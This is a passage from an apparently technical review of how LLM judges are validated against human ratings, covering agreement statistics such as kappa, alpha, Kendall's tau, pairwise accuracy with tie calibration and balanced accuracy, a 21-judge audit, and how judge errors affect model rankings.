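On single labels, judge A agrees with people on all 100 answers and judge B on only 70. On defensible labels, judge B agrees on all 100 and judge A on only 70. Under the developer's policy, people would want 50 of the answers blocked. Judge B finds all 50 and judge A finds 20, so a developer who validated the judges on single labels would pick the wrong one.

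Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with eight commercial models. In a toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked second to last as a judge on single labels but first on defensible ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on single labels, but its decisions to allow or suppress a text were 30% less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small's.

These results depend on simulated answers, because nobody had asked the human raters which labels they found defensible. Guerdan and colleagues varied the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one, within the range they had measured for the judges. That range was wide (from 0.1 to 0.53 for the fluency of summaries), and the best single-label metric did almost as well as theirs until the probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3. The experiments therefore show that forced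 choice can mislead badly, but how often it does so in practice depends on how real raters resolve doubtful cases.

Collecting more single-label data won't answer that question. If 35% of raters say yes, the other 65% may all rule yes out or may all think it possible, and the counts are the same either way. Guerdan and colleagues' first recommendation is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Otherwise, raters can mark every defensible label, which takes more effort. For existing single-label data, a sample of 100 items rated both ways was enough to recover most of the benefit. The method covers only scales with a fixed set of options, so it does not apply to a judge that gives a continuous score from 1 to 100.

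### Experts, crowdworkers and users

How good a judge looks also depends on which people it is compared with. SummEval has ratings from five crowdworkers as well as the three experts. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimated the quality of each summary from the human ratings and again from the ratings of seven open-weight judges with at least 7 billion parameters. The rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.408 when the human ratings came from everyone and 0.688 when they came only from the experts. A developer who had only the combined human ratings might have rejected judges that follow the experts fairly closely.

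Unlike other raters, users usually know which model they are using. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how much this matters with 162 participants. Each participant used one of six GPT or Claude models for three tasks: describing an image for a generator to reproduce, writing an outreach message and inventing funny acronyms. Before starting, they read a page that introduced either the actual model, a better one from the same family or a worse one, with 54 people in each group.

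Before typing a prompt, people who expected a better model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, while those who expected a worse one rated it at 4.79. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people actually used (standardised coefficient 0.44), while the model's description had no detectable effect (0.14, p = 0.276).

Morabito and colleagues then asked what predicted the change in each person's impression, using one scale for usefulness and ease of use and another for perceived intelligence:

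| Predictor | Usefulness and ease | Perceived intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Gain in confidence at the task | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither coefficient for quality was statistically significant, while the other four were. The true difference is probably somewhat smaller than this contrast implies. GPT-5 scored the finished work, and its scores correlated at only 0.301 with those of human raters, whose scores correlated at 0.298 with one another. A measure that noisy tends to show a weak relation with anything. Expectations and impressions both came from the participant's own questionnaire, so general satisfaction could have raised both.

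The manipulation itself doesn't have this weakness, because Morabito and colleagues assigned the descriptions at random. Its result supports their advice to hide the model's identity from raters or measure what the raters expected. Chatbot Arena hides the names until people vote, though some users may recognise a model by its style. The result is more worrying for satisfaction surveys and ratings inside a product, where users see the model's name.

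### Target or measurement

These problems bear on an older question, whether human ratings define what an evaluator should measure or are one fallible measurement of it.

The first view is strongest for qualities defined by how people respond. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) gives an example from grammar, where researchers build pairs of sentences that differ in one feature and label one sentence in each pair unacceptable. Language models match these labels better than people do, but people's "errors" often reflect real variation in what speakers accept. An LLM used to check the labels will confirm them and miss where speakers disagree. On this view, a judge that predicts the official answer better than people do is a worse measure of these qualities.

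*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) argues that a mismatch between an LLM and a human coder should not automatically count as the LLM's error, since the text or the coding rule may be unclear. In its text-labelling tasks, LLMs agreed with trained human coders much better than crowdworkers did, and texts that the coders disagreed on also tended to cause disagreement among the LLMs and among the crowdworkers.

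Both views seem right about different criteria. Whether a reply is pleasant to read depends on its readers, but whether a calculation is correct does not. A panel that misses a mistake in the calculation is wrong even if its members agree, so developers can check ratings of correctness against a proof, a document or a specialist. Helpfulness is harder to judge because it involves both kinds of criteria. A user can say whether medical advice was welcome, for example, but may not know that the dose it gave was wrong.

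### Agreement among judges

Human ratings are expensive and fallible, but agreement among several LLM judges is not enough to justify replacing them, because judges that share the same errors will also agree. The judges' ratings still have to be compared with human ones. LLM judges often agree very well with one another. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of translation and grammar in many languages, three LLM judges reached an alpha of 0.82 on 300 items, compared with 0.69 among three people. The paper calls the panel's average a reliable stand-in for human consensus, and it did compare that average with the human one.

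Mukherjee and colleagues measured the two kinds of agreement side by side. Their five judges, among them GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, graded 1,182 answers on three rubrics. All the figures are average correlations between individual raters:

| Rubric | Judge and judge | Judge and person | Person and person | Judge–person as share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
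| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

The judges agreed with one another about as well as people did on the last two rubrics, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, so the first column alone gives no reason to worry. Only task quality had requirements that a rater could verify, and on that rubric the judges came close to the human level.

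Averaging more judges improved agreement with human raters, but only up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge correlated at about 0.25 with the mean of two raters. The average of five judges reached about 0.38, and a held-out person reached 0.43. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges gives about 0.40, because averaging cannot remove the errors that the judges share. For hallucinations, the extrapolated correlation is only about 0.01 below the held-out person's, which is too small a gap to firmly claim that no panel could match a person.

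The contrast between verifiable and subjective criteria is plausible, but only one rubric represents the verifiable side. The gap between judge–judge and judge–person agreement also varied greatly by language. It was 0.227 in Bengali and 0.005 in Telugu.

Agreement among LLM judges can still help rule out bad ones. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had to choose a judge for an AI coach for dental hygiene students before any expert had time to grade the coach's feedback. Two small models, each trained on three different amounts of data, produced 1,200 responses. Three judges that run on local hardware and two commercial ones, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, scored the responses on seven criteria. A local judge passed on a criterion if its rank correlation with the commercial judges was not detectably different from the commercial judges'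 correlation with each other. It had to pass on at least four criteria to go forward. Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B each passed on six, and Granite-4.2-30B passed on one.

Some of the most useful findings came from simpler checks. Thirty-five responses had run on until they hit the length limit, mostly with repeated or unrelated text. On a scale from 0 to 1, four judges' relevance scores were 0.37 to 0.55 lower for these responses than for intact ones, but Granite's were almost the same (0.979 against 0.992). A person without dental expertise could see that something is wrong with Granite's scoring here.

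Passing the screen is much weaker evidence than failing it. The commercial judges' own correlation on safety, the criterion that matters most, was only 0.339, which sets a low bar. A judge can also pass because the data are too noisy to show a difference, and DeShong and colleagues say the rule doesn't establish equivalence. They have not yet carried out their last stage, in which experts grade the responses without seeing the judges' scores.

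### Whether people and judges find the same items hard

Agreement among judges might have a more modest use in showing developers where they need human raters. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* proposes sending people the texts on which LLMs disagree. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) offers some support from court opinions, where models were less certain about questions on which human annotators agreed less.

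Cong and colleagues found little such overlap in SummEval. They fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing, separately to the eight human raters and to 17 open-weight judges of 0.8 to 14 billion parameters. For two neighbouring grades c and c + 1, it assumes that

log [P(c + 1) / P(c)] = quality of the summary − severity of the rater − severity of the criterion − threshold between the grades

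The fitted model predicts a grade for every rater, summary and criterion. Cong and colleagues define residual hardness as the average distance between the predicted and actual grades. If the model predicts 4.2 for each of three raters and they give 5, 3 and 4, the distances are 0.8, 1.2 and 0.2, and the residual hardness is 0.73.

The human and machine estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.371. For hardness, the correlation was 0.089 across 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, and 0.092 when only the experts and the larger judges were included. Cong and colleagues also counted a combination as hard for people or for the judges if its hardness was above that group's median. On consistency, 74.7% of combinations were hard for the judges and 50.8% for people. On coherence, 34.8% were hard for the judges and 57.3% for people.

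Each hardness value rests on three or eight human grades, and the resulting noise pulls the correlation toward zero, so the real overlap is probably larger than 0.09. The measure also leaves out hardness that comes from a summary's overall quality, which people and machines may share. Still, noise does not readily explain why the two groups differ in opposite directions on consistency and coherence. If the pattern holds for stronger judges, sending people only the items on which LLMs disagree would catch many doubtful factual checks but miss summaries on whose coherence people disagree and LLMs agree.

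## Statistics of agreement

Each statistic of agreement leaves something out, so a developer has to choose one that captures what matters for the decision. A judge's grades can correlate perfectly with a person's without ever matching them, for example if the judge always grades one point lower. A judge can also match a person's grades 90% of the time without detecting a single mistake, by passing every answer when the person fails only 10% of them.

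### Six statistics on one table

Suppose a person and three judges grade six answers on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Judge A | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Judge B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge C | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Judge A makes two errors. Judge B always grades one point too high. Judge C keeps the person's order but spreads the grades more widely.

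**Percent agreement** (p_o) is the share of answers that get the same grade from both raters. Judge A matches the person on 4 of 6 answers, or 67%, and judges B and C match on none. The statistic treats a one-point difference the same as a four-point difference, and it counts matches due to chance as full agreement.

**Cohen's kappa** corrects for luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned grades at random, each in their usual proportions. It is the sum, over all grades, of one rater's share of that grade times the other's. The person and judge A each give grades 2, 3 and 4 a third of the time, so p_e = 3 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 1/3 and κ = (0.667 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.50. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. This basic form still ignores how far apart two grades are.

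**Krippendorff's alpha** compares disagreements instead of matches, and works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For numerical grades, D_o is the average squared difference between two grades of the same answer. D_e is the average squared difference between any two of the 12 grades, whichever answers they belong to. For judge A, D_o = 2/6 = 0.33 and D_e = 1.45, so α = 0.77. For labels without an order, every mismatch counts as 1.

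**Pearson's r** measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the two raters' averages. For judge A, this is 3 / √(4 × 4) = 0.75. Adding a point to every grade, or doubling every grade, leaves r unchanged.

**Spearman's rho** is Pearson's r computed on ranks, with tied answers sharing their average rank. It therefore also ignores the spacing between grades.

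**Kendall's tau** looks at pairs of answers. Six answers make 15 pairs. C is the number of pairs that the person and the judge put in the same order, and D the number they put in opposite orders. T_h is the number of pairs that only the person ties, T_m the number that only the judge ties, and T_hm the number that both tie. The common version is

τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)]

For judge A, C = 9, D = 1, T_h = 2, T_m = 2 and T_hm = 1, so τ_b = 8 / √(12 × 12) = 0.67.

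| Statistic | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (numerical) | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pearson's r | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Spearman's rho | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judge that matches the person most often has the lowest correlations. Judges B and C are both off by exactly one point on every answer, but C gets a higher alpha because its grades vary more, which raises D_e.

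The best judge depends on the use. Judges B and C both pick out the best answers perfectly. If a developer publishes only answers graded 4 or higher, the person's grades would let through answers 5 and 6. Judge C would let through the same two, even though it never gives the same grade as the person. Judge B would let through four answers, and judge A would let through two, one of which the person would have rejected.

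### When one label dominates

Suppose people mark 90 of 100 answers correct, and a judge marks all 100 correct. Agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. Kappa is zero because the judge gives every answer the same mark, which does not help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Kappa can also be low for a useful judge, because it depends on how common each label is. A judge that catches half of the wrong answers and fails 5.6% of the correct ones has a kappa of 0.44 if 10% of the answers are wrong, but only 0.13 if 1% are wrong. Because of this dependence, a higher agreement rate can come with a lower kappa. *ContextAdapt* (2026) reports that two LLM judges agreed on 90.8% of outcomes in one dataset, with a kappa of 0.453, and on 83.7% in another, with a kappa of 0.491. The kappa formula implies that chance agreement was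 about 83% in the first dataset and 68% in the second.

Some researchers respond by dropping kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out because its validation sets are deliberately lopsided, and reports two substitutes. One is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK), which for two labels is simply 2p_o − 1. The other is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement in a way that stays small when one label dominates. Both avoid the low values, but they can also hide a useless judge:

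| 100 answers, 10 of them wrong | Judge passes everything | Judge catches 5 wrong answers and fails 5 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.50 | 0.72 |

PABAK gives the two judges the same score, and AC1 scores the one that passes everything slightly higher. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) takes the safer approach of reporting raw agreement alongside kappa and alpha, since safety labels are often nearly all "no". The underlying problem is having too few cases of the rare label, which no formula can correct.

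The last row of the table comes from a different approach. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that correcting for chance is beside the point when a trusted label exists for each answer. They start from a common use of judges, which is to estimate how often each model does something, such as break a safety rule. If x is a model's true rate, the judge reports

y = TPR × x + FPR × (1 − x)

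TPR is the share of real violations that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If these two rates are the same for both models, a true difference Δx between the models becomes

Δy = (TPR − FPR) × Δx

The factor TPR − FPR is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. Balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's success rates on violations and on harmless answers, equals (J + 1) / 2. Neither depends on how common violations are.

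In one example, 83 of 1,000 answers are violations. One judge catches 63 of them and raises 133 false alarms, while a second catches 47 and raises 69. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). If two models' violation rates really differ by 10 percentage points, the first judge will show a difference of 6.1 points on average and the second 4.9.

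That helps in estimating the size of a difference but does little to help detect it, because the first judge's false alarms also add random variation. Dividing J by the standard deviation of a single verdict gives 1.55 for the first judge and 1.53 for the second, so the two would need about the same number of answers to detect the difference. Collot and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which they picked one of three judges by its score on a labelled set. Choosing by balanced accuracy selected the judge that ranked models best in 75.2% of simulations, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. However, they drew TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so many simulated judges were worse than any a developer would consider.

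*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary et al., 2024) compared percent agreement with Scott's pi, a variant of kappa that calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled labels. Thirteen judges, including two simple text-matching programs, marked nine models' answers to trivia questions. Percent agreement was high for nearly all the judges. Llama-3 8B, for example, agreed with people well over 80% of the time, but its pi was only 0.59. Judges with a pi above 0.80 gave models scores within 5 points of the human scores.

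Errors of more than 10 points in a model's score have been reported with agreement above 90%. These two figures can't describe the same answers. Each disagreement changes the score by at most one answer, so 90% agreement limits the error to 10 points. An average agreement rate over several models can hide a larger error for one of them, which is a good reason to report agreement separately for each model.

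### Why ties break rank correlations

Human ratings contain many ties. On the 1-to-3 scale that Doostmohammadi and colleagues used, people gave the same correctness grade to both answers in 55.7% of pairs, averaged over the English tasks. Ties are also a problem in the yearly comparison of automatic evaluators at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where expert translators mark the errors in each translation. Many translations now have no errors, so they get the same score.

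Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, show with six translations how Kendall's tau goes wrong. The numbers are error scores:

| | Scores | Pairs right, out of 15 | τ_b | Tau without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | | | |
| Evaluator 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 14 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Evaluator 2 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Evaluator 1 recognises that four translations are equally good but ranks the other two in the wrong order. Evaluator 2 invents differences between the four equal translations. The two evaluators have about the same τ_b. The last column uses (C − D) / (C + D), which leaves out every tied pair and gives evaluator 2 a perfect score.

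Some versions of tau that WMT previously used penalize ties instead. One counts every tie by the evaluator as a wrong ordering if people saw a difference. GEMBA, an LLM judge for translations, scored −0.344 on this version when using GPT-3.5. Breaking its ties at random raised the score to about 0.15, though random choices add no information.

Pearson's r is undefined when a rater gives every answer the same grade, because no grade differs from the average and the formula divides zero by zero. Spearman's rho and τ_b are undefined for the same reason. On one of the Linköping group's tasks, for example, the human score was 1 for every answer.

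Researchers often compute a correlation separately for each source sentence, across the systems that translated it, and then average the results. They leave out sentences where the correlation is undefined, which happens when an evaluator gives every translation the same score. An evaluator can therefore raise its average by giving constant scores on hard sentences. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded the scores of Metric-X, a trained neural evaluator, into a few broad bands, its average τ_b rose substantially. In an actual ranking, the same effect put an evaluator called MaTESe ahead of Metric-X by 0.281 to 0.270, because MaTESe's average covered only 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 sentences, Metric-X won by 0.296 to 0.281.

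### Pairwise accuracy and tie calibration

The remedy that Deutsch and colleagues propose is pairwise accuracy, which counts a tie as right if people also saw a tie:

pairwise accuracy = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

The denominator is the total number of pairs, so the statistic is always defined. In the example above, it is 14/15 = 0.93 for evaluator 1 and 9/15 = 0.60 for evaluator 2.

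This alone would be unfair to evaluators with continuous scores. ROUGE-L or BERTScore may give two equally good answers 0.61 and 0.62, and so miss a tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by choosing a threshold ε (epsilon) and treating two scores as equal if they differ by no more than ε. The procedure is:

1. List all pairs of answers and the difference between the evaluator's two scores for each.
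2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Start with ε = 0 and compute pairwise accuracy.
4. Raise ε to the next difference in the list, turn that pair into a tie, and compute pairwise accuracy again.
5. At the end of the list, keep the ε that gave the highest accuracy.

Suppose people grade four answers 1, 1, 2 and 3, and an evaluator scores them 0.20, 0.24, 0.60 and 0.52. The scores differ for the first two answers, which people tied, and reverse the order of the last two, so they agree with the grades on 4 of the 6 pairs.

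| ε | Pair that becomes a tie | Effect | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | 4/6 |
| 0.04 | 1 and 2 | wrong to right | 5/6 |
| 0.08 | 3 and 4 | still wrong | 5/6 |
| 0.28 | 2 and 4 | right to wrong | 4/6 |
| 0.32 | 1 and 4 | right to wrong | 3/6 |
| 0.36 | 2 and 3 | right to wrong | 2/6 |
| 0.40 | 1 and 3 | right to wrong | 1/6 |

The best accuracy is 5/6, at a threshold of 0.04 or 0.08. A threshold chosen on one dataset may not work as well on another. For BLEURT, another neural evaluator, Deutsch and colleagues found that a threshold from one year's English–German translations worked almost as well on the next year's, but a Chinese–English threshold did not, probably because the share of human ties had risen from 23% to 41%. Calibrating on the test data, as they recommend, makes the comparison between evaluators fairer, but gives each evaluator a small advantage it would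 not have on new answers.

The last row of the table shows the baseline. When every pair is a tie for the evaluator, C, D and T_h are all zero, and T_m + T_hm is the number of all pairs. Therefore

pairwise accuracy = T_hm / (all pairs) = share of pairs that people tie

An evaluator that gives every answer the same score reaches this value. In tie calibration, ε can always be set large enough to make every pair a tie, so an evaluator whose threshold is chosen on the test data never falls below this value.

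The baseline for pairwise accuracy can be high. On the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, it was 0.534, and one evaluator with a negative τ_b matched it. The best of the 17 evaluators scored 0.605, which is only (0.605 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) = 15% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score. Chatbot studies need the same comparison. In Doostmohammadi and colleagues' English tasks, the baseline averages about 0.56, and GPT-4 without reference answers scored 0.62.

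### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Suppose people give each of four answers a 1, the lowest grade, and a judge gives each a 3, the highest. Both tie all six pairs, so pairwise accuracy is 1.0, the same score the judge would get by giving every answer a 1. Doostmohammadi and colleagues point out this weakness, which is the most extreme form of the constant offset. Pairwise accuracy compares only the order of answers. Comparing the average grades (1 and 3) shows the error.

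Tie calibration can give any evaluator a perfect score on a task where people tie every pair, because the best ε is then one that ties everything. To avoid this, the Linköping group chose one ε per evaluator using all tasks together. The values were 0.061 for ROUGE-L, 0.133 for BERTScore and 0 for GPT-4, which used the same three grades as people.

The statistic also ignores the size of a difference. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) object in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* that it penalizes getting a trivial difference wrong as heavily as confusing an excellent translation with a terrible one. On English–German data from 2024, BLEU, an old word-overlap measure, scored 0.431. Two evaluators that gave the same score to all translations of a sentence got 0.429, and the best of the 26 evaluators got 0.542. The evaluator that came sixth saw only the translation, without the source text or a reference,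 so it could judge whether a sentence read well but not whether its meaning was correct.

They instead take the score differences between translations of the same sentence and compute Pearson's r on all of them together. Constant evaluators then score 0, and the one that sees only the translation drops to 16th. A second and third round of human ratings come 1st and 2nd, whereas pairwise accuracy had ranked them 5th and 8th among the evaluators in an earlier dataset. This supports the new statistic if people are the better raters. However, a single extreme score can distort it, as with any Pearson correlation.

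Tie calibration is also disputed. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) calls it unreliable, citing *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (Perrella, Proietti and colleagues, 2024), which tested WMT's methods with evaluators that, like those above, lack essential information.

### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest study to apply several of these statistics to the same LLM judges. It collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026 from 21 models by nine providers, from the small Qwen 3 8B to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All the judges compared pairs of answers using a single prompt and the least random output setting. Models with built-in reasoning had it switched off or limited.

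The pairs came from three benchmarks. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons in which humans voted for one answer, the other or a tie. JudgeBench supplied 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. RewardBench's standard loader always puts the preferred answer first, so the correct label is the same for every pair. Chance agreement then equals observed agreement and kappa is zero for every judge, so the researchers randomised the order.

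The first of three tests compared each judge's verdicts with the benchmark's labels. The second repeated every comparison three to five times in both orders, for 17 judges on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The third measured position and length bias on MT-Bench.

On MT-Bench, raw agreement was between 79% and 85%, while kappa was between 0.376 and 0.511, a gap of 34 to 41 points. The gap averaged about 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell answers apart.

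The judges' ranking also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Some of this difference is noise, since 13 of the 21 judges have MT-Bench kappas between 0.430 and 0.465, each with a standard error of roughly 0.015. JudgeBench separates the judges much more clearly, with kappas from 0.271 to 0.875.

The audit defines **position bias** as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons won by the answer in position A, when each pair appears in both orders. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, and was below 0.05 for 12 judges. Qwen was the most biased judge but also the most repeatable, with an alpha of 0.992 between its earlier and later verdicts on the same pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125.

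The reported size of these biases is doubtful. If a judge always names a winner, the share of wins going to one position can differ from 0.5 by at most half the fraction of pairs whose verdict flips with the order. Qwen's verdict flipped on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs, so its bias should be at most about 0.095. The reported figure may be the difference between the two positions' win rates, which would be twice as large, or ties may have reduced the number of wins. The main finding holds either way, because Qwen's verdicts almost never changed on a rerun but changed on nearly one pair in five when the answers swapped places.

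Norman and colleagues measured **length bias** as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two answers. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they conclude that length matters much less than it did for judges in 2023, at least with their prompt. But the measure doesn't control for quality. If longer answers are sometimes better, a perfect judge will show a positive correlation, and a correlation of zero could hide a bias towards short answers. Values this close to zero are also surprising on MT-Bench, where Chen and colleagues could predict many of the human votes from surface features such as length. A test that lengthens an answer without improving it would be more convincing.

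### Where the gap comes from

Norman and colleagues explain the large gap on MT-Bench by its three balanced labels (A, B and tie), which they say raise chance agreement to about 1/3. The formula for kappa contradicts this. Rearranged, it gives the gap directly:

p_o − κ = p_e × (1 − p_o) / (1 − p_e)

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge with the highest kappa on MT-Bench, had an agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. With an agreement of 0.849, the formula gives:

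| Chance agreement | Kappa | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (three balanced labels) | 0.77 | 8 points |
| 1/2 (two balanced labels) | 0.70 | 15 points |
| 0.69 | 0.51 | 34 points |

Balanced labels reduce chance agreement. To produce the reported kappa, chance agreement would have to be 69%. For that to happen with two labels, the judge and the people would both have to favor the same label, choosing it about 81% of the time.

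A better explanation is that the two figures describe different data. The audit defines raw agreement without the comparisons that people called a tie, but its kappa uses all three labels. Judges do much worse when ties count. If chance agreement is 1/3, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to an agreement of

p_o = 1/3 + 0.511 × 2/3 = 0.674

The gap of 34 points then splits into 17.5 points for leaving out ties (0.849 − 0.674) and 16.3 points for the chance correction (0.674 − 0.511). If judges rarely call a tie, chance agreement is closer to 0.4, and the part due to ties shrinks to about 14 points. So leaving ties out of only one of the figures accounts for between about 40% and just over half of the gap. Calculating the exact share would require the individual verdicts.

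The original MT-Bench study supports this reading. Zheng and colleagues reported 85% agreement without ties, which becomes 0.70 after correcting for a chance level of 50%. Their 66% agreement with ties becomes 0.49 after correcting for a chance level of 33%. The 0.49 is close to the audit's kappas, and 0.70 is the figure to read alongside "85% agreement".

RewardBench can be used as another check because its labels include no ties. With two balanced labels, the gap should equal the judge's error rate, 1 − p_o. The 21 judges' average error rate on RewardBench was 8.8%, close to the average gap of about 10 points.

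Raw agreement still should not be the headline figure. The audit is right to recommend reporting kappa or alpha next to it, swapping positions, repeating runs and using at least two benchmarks. But raw agreement and kappa should cover the same items and labels. Otherwise, the difference between them will reflect both the correction for chance and the change in data. The drop from 85% agreement to a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench partly reflects trouble with ties. This matters if a developer needs to know when two models are equally good, but much less if only clear wins count.

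### Matching the statistic to the question

| Data | Question | Statistic | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from two raters | Do they choose the same label? | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa | How often each rater uses each label; whether ties count |
| Labels or grades from several raters, or with gaps | How well do the raters agree as a group? | Krippendorff's alpha | Which distance it uses (labels, ranks or numbers) |
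| Yes-or-no verdicts with trusted labels | Can the judge compare how often models do something? | Balanced accuracy or Youden's J | Success rates on each label |
| Numerical scores | Do the judge's scores rise in step with people's? | Pearson's r | Difference between the averages; a plot to reveal outliers |
| Scores on different scales, with few ties | Is the order the same? | Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau-b | Number of items or groups left out as undefined |
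| Grades with many ties | Does the judge order pairs as people do, including ties? | Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration | Share of human ties, the threshold and the average grades |
| Grades with a pass mark | Do the same answers pass? | Kappa on pass or fail | Wrong passes and wrong fails |

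## Scoring single answers and ranking models

A developer can draw three kinds of conclusion from a judge's scores, and each needs its own evidence:

- Item-level scoring: the judge scores a given answer as people would. This matters when a program blocks, publishes or trains on single answers.
- Ranking: the judge puts a set of models in the order that people would. This matters when a developer has to pick one of them.
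- Estimation: the judge gets a model's average right, or the gap between two models. This matters for a statement such as "the new version is 4 points better".

Ranking and estimation are claims about whole systems. A judge that makes many mistakes on single answers can still rank models correctly, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel when scores are averaged.

### How errors cancel

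Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and a judge passes a share a of the good ones and a share b of the bad ones. If a share p of a model's answers is good, its expected score follows the formula that Collot and colleagues used for violation rates:

expected score = p × a + (1 − p) × b = b + p(a − b)

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, two models with 100 answers each would score as follows:

| True accuracy | Good answers passed | Bad answers passed | Judge's score | Wrong verdicts |
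|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 54 of 60 | 8 of 40 | 0.62 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.55 | 15 |

About one verdict in seven is wrong, but the better model still ranks first, and its score is only 2 points too high. The estimated gap between the models is 7 points instead of the true 10, because the formula multiplies every gap by a − b.

In principle, any judge with a greater than b preserves the order of the models, but a weak judge requires far more answers to show it. With perfect grading, a 10-point gap reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 190 answers per model, if the two sets of answers are independent. With the judge in the table, this takes about 380. A judge with a = 0.55 and b = 0.45 shrinks the gap to one point, and reaching the same threshold takes about 19,000 answers per model.

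All this assumes a and b are the same for every model. If the judge passed 35% of the weaker model's bad answers instead of 20%, that model would score 0.625 and rank first.

Equal error rates are enough only when there are two grades, as Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *LLMs Judging LLMs*. Take a scale of 1 (bad), 2 (middling) and 3 (good), and a judge that grades bad and good answers correctly but gives a 1 to 80% of middling answers. Model A gives only middling answers, while 60% of model B's are bad and 40% are good:

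| | True average | Judge's average |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Model B | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The judge treats both models alike but still ranks them in the wrong order. A perfect judge would give exactly the same grades if 80% of model A's answers were bad and the rest middling, so the grades alone can't show which model is better. Adding more questions or judges doesn't help. Vossler and colleagues also checked how much rankings on five datasets changed under different assumptions about the judges' quality. The rankings were stable on some datasets, including SummEval, but not on Omni-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems.

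### Leaderboards scored by machines

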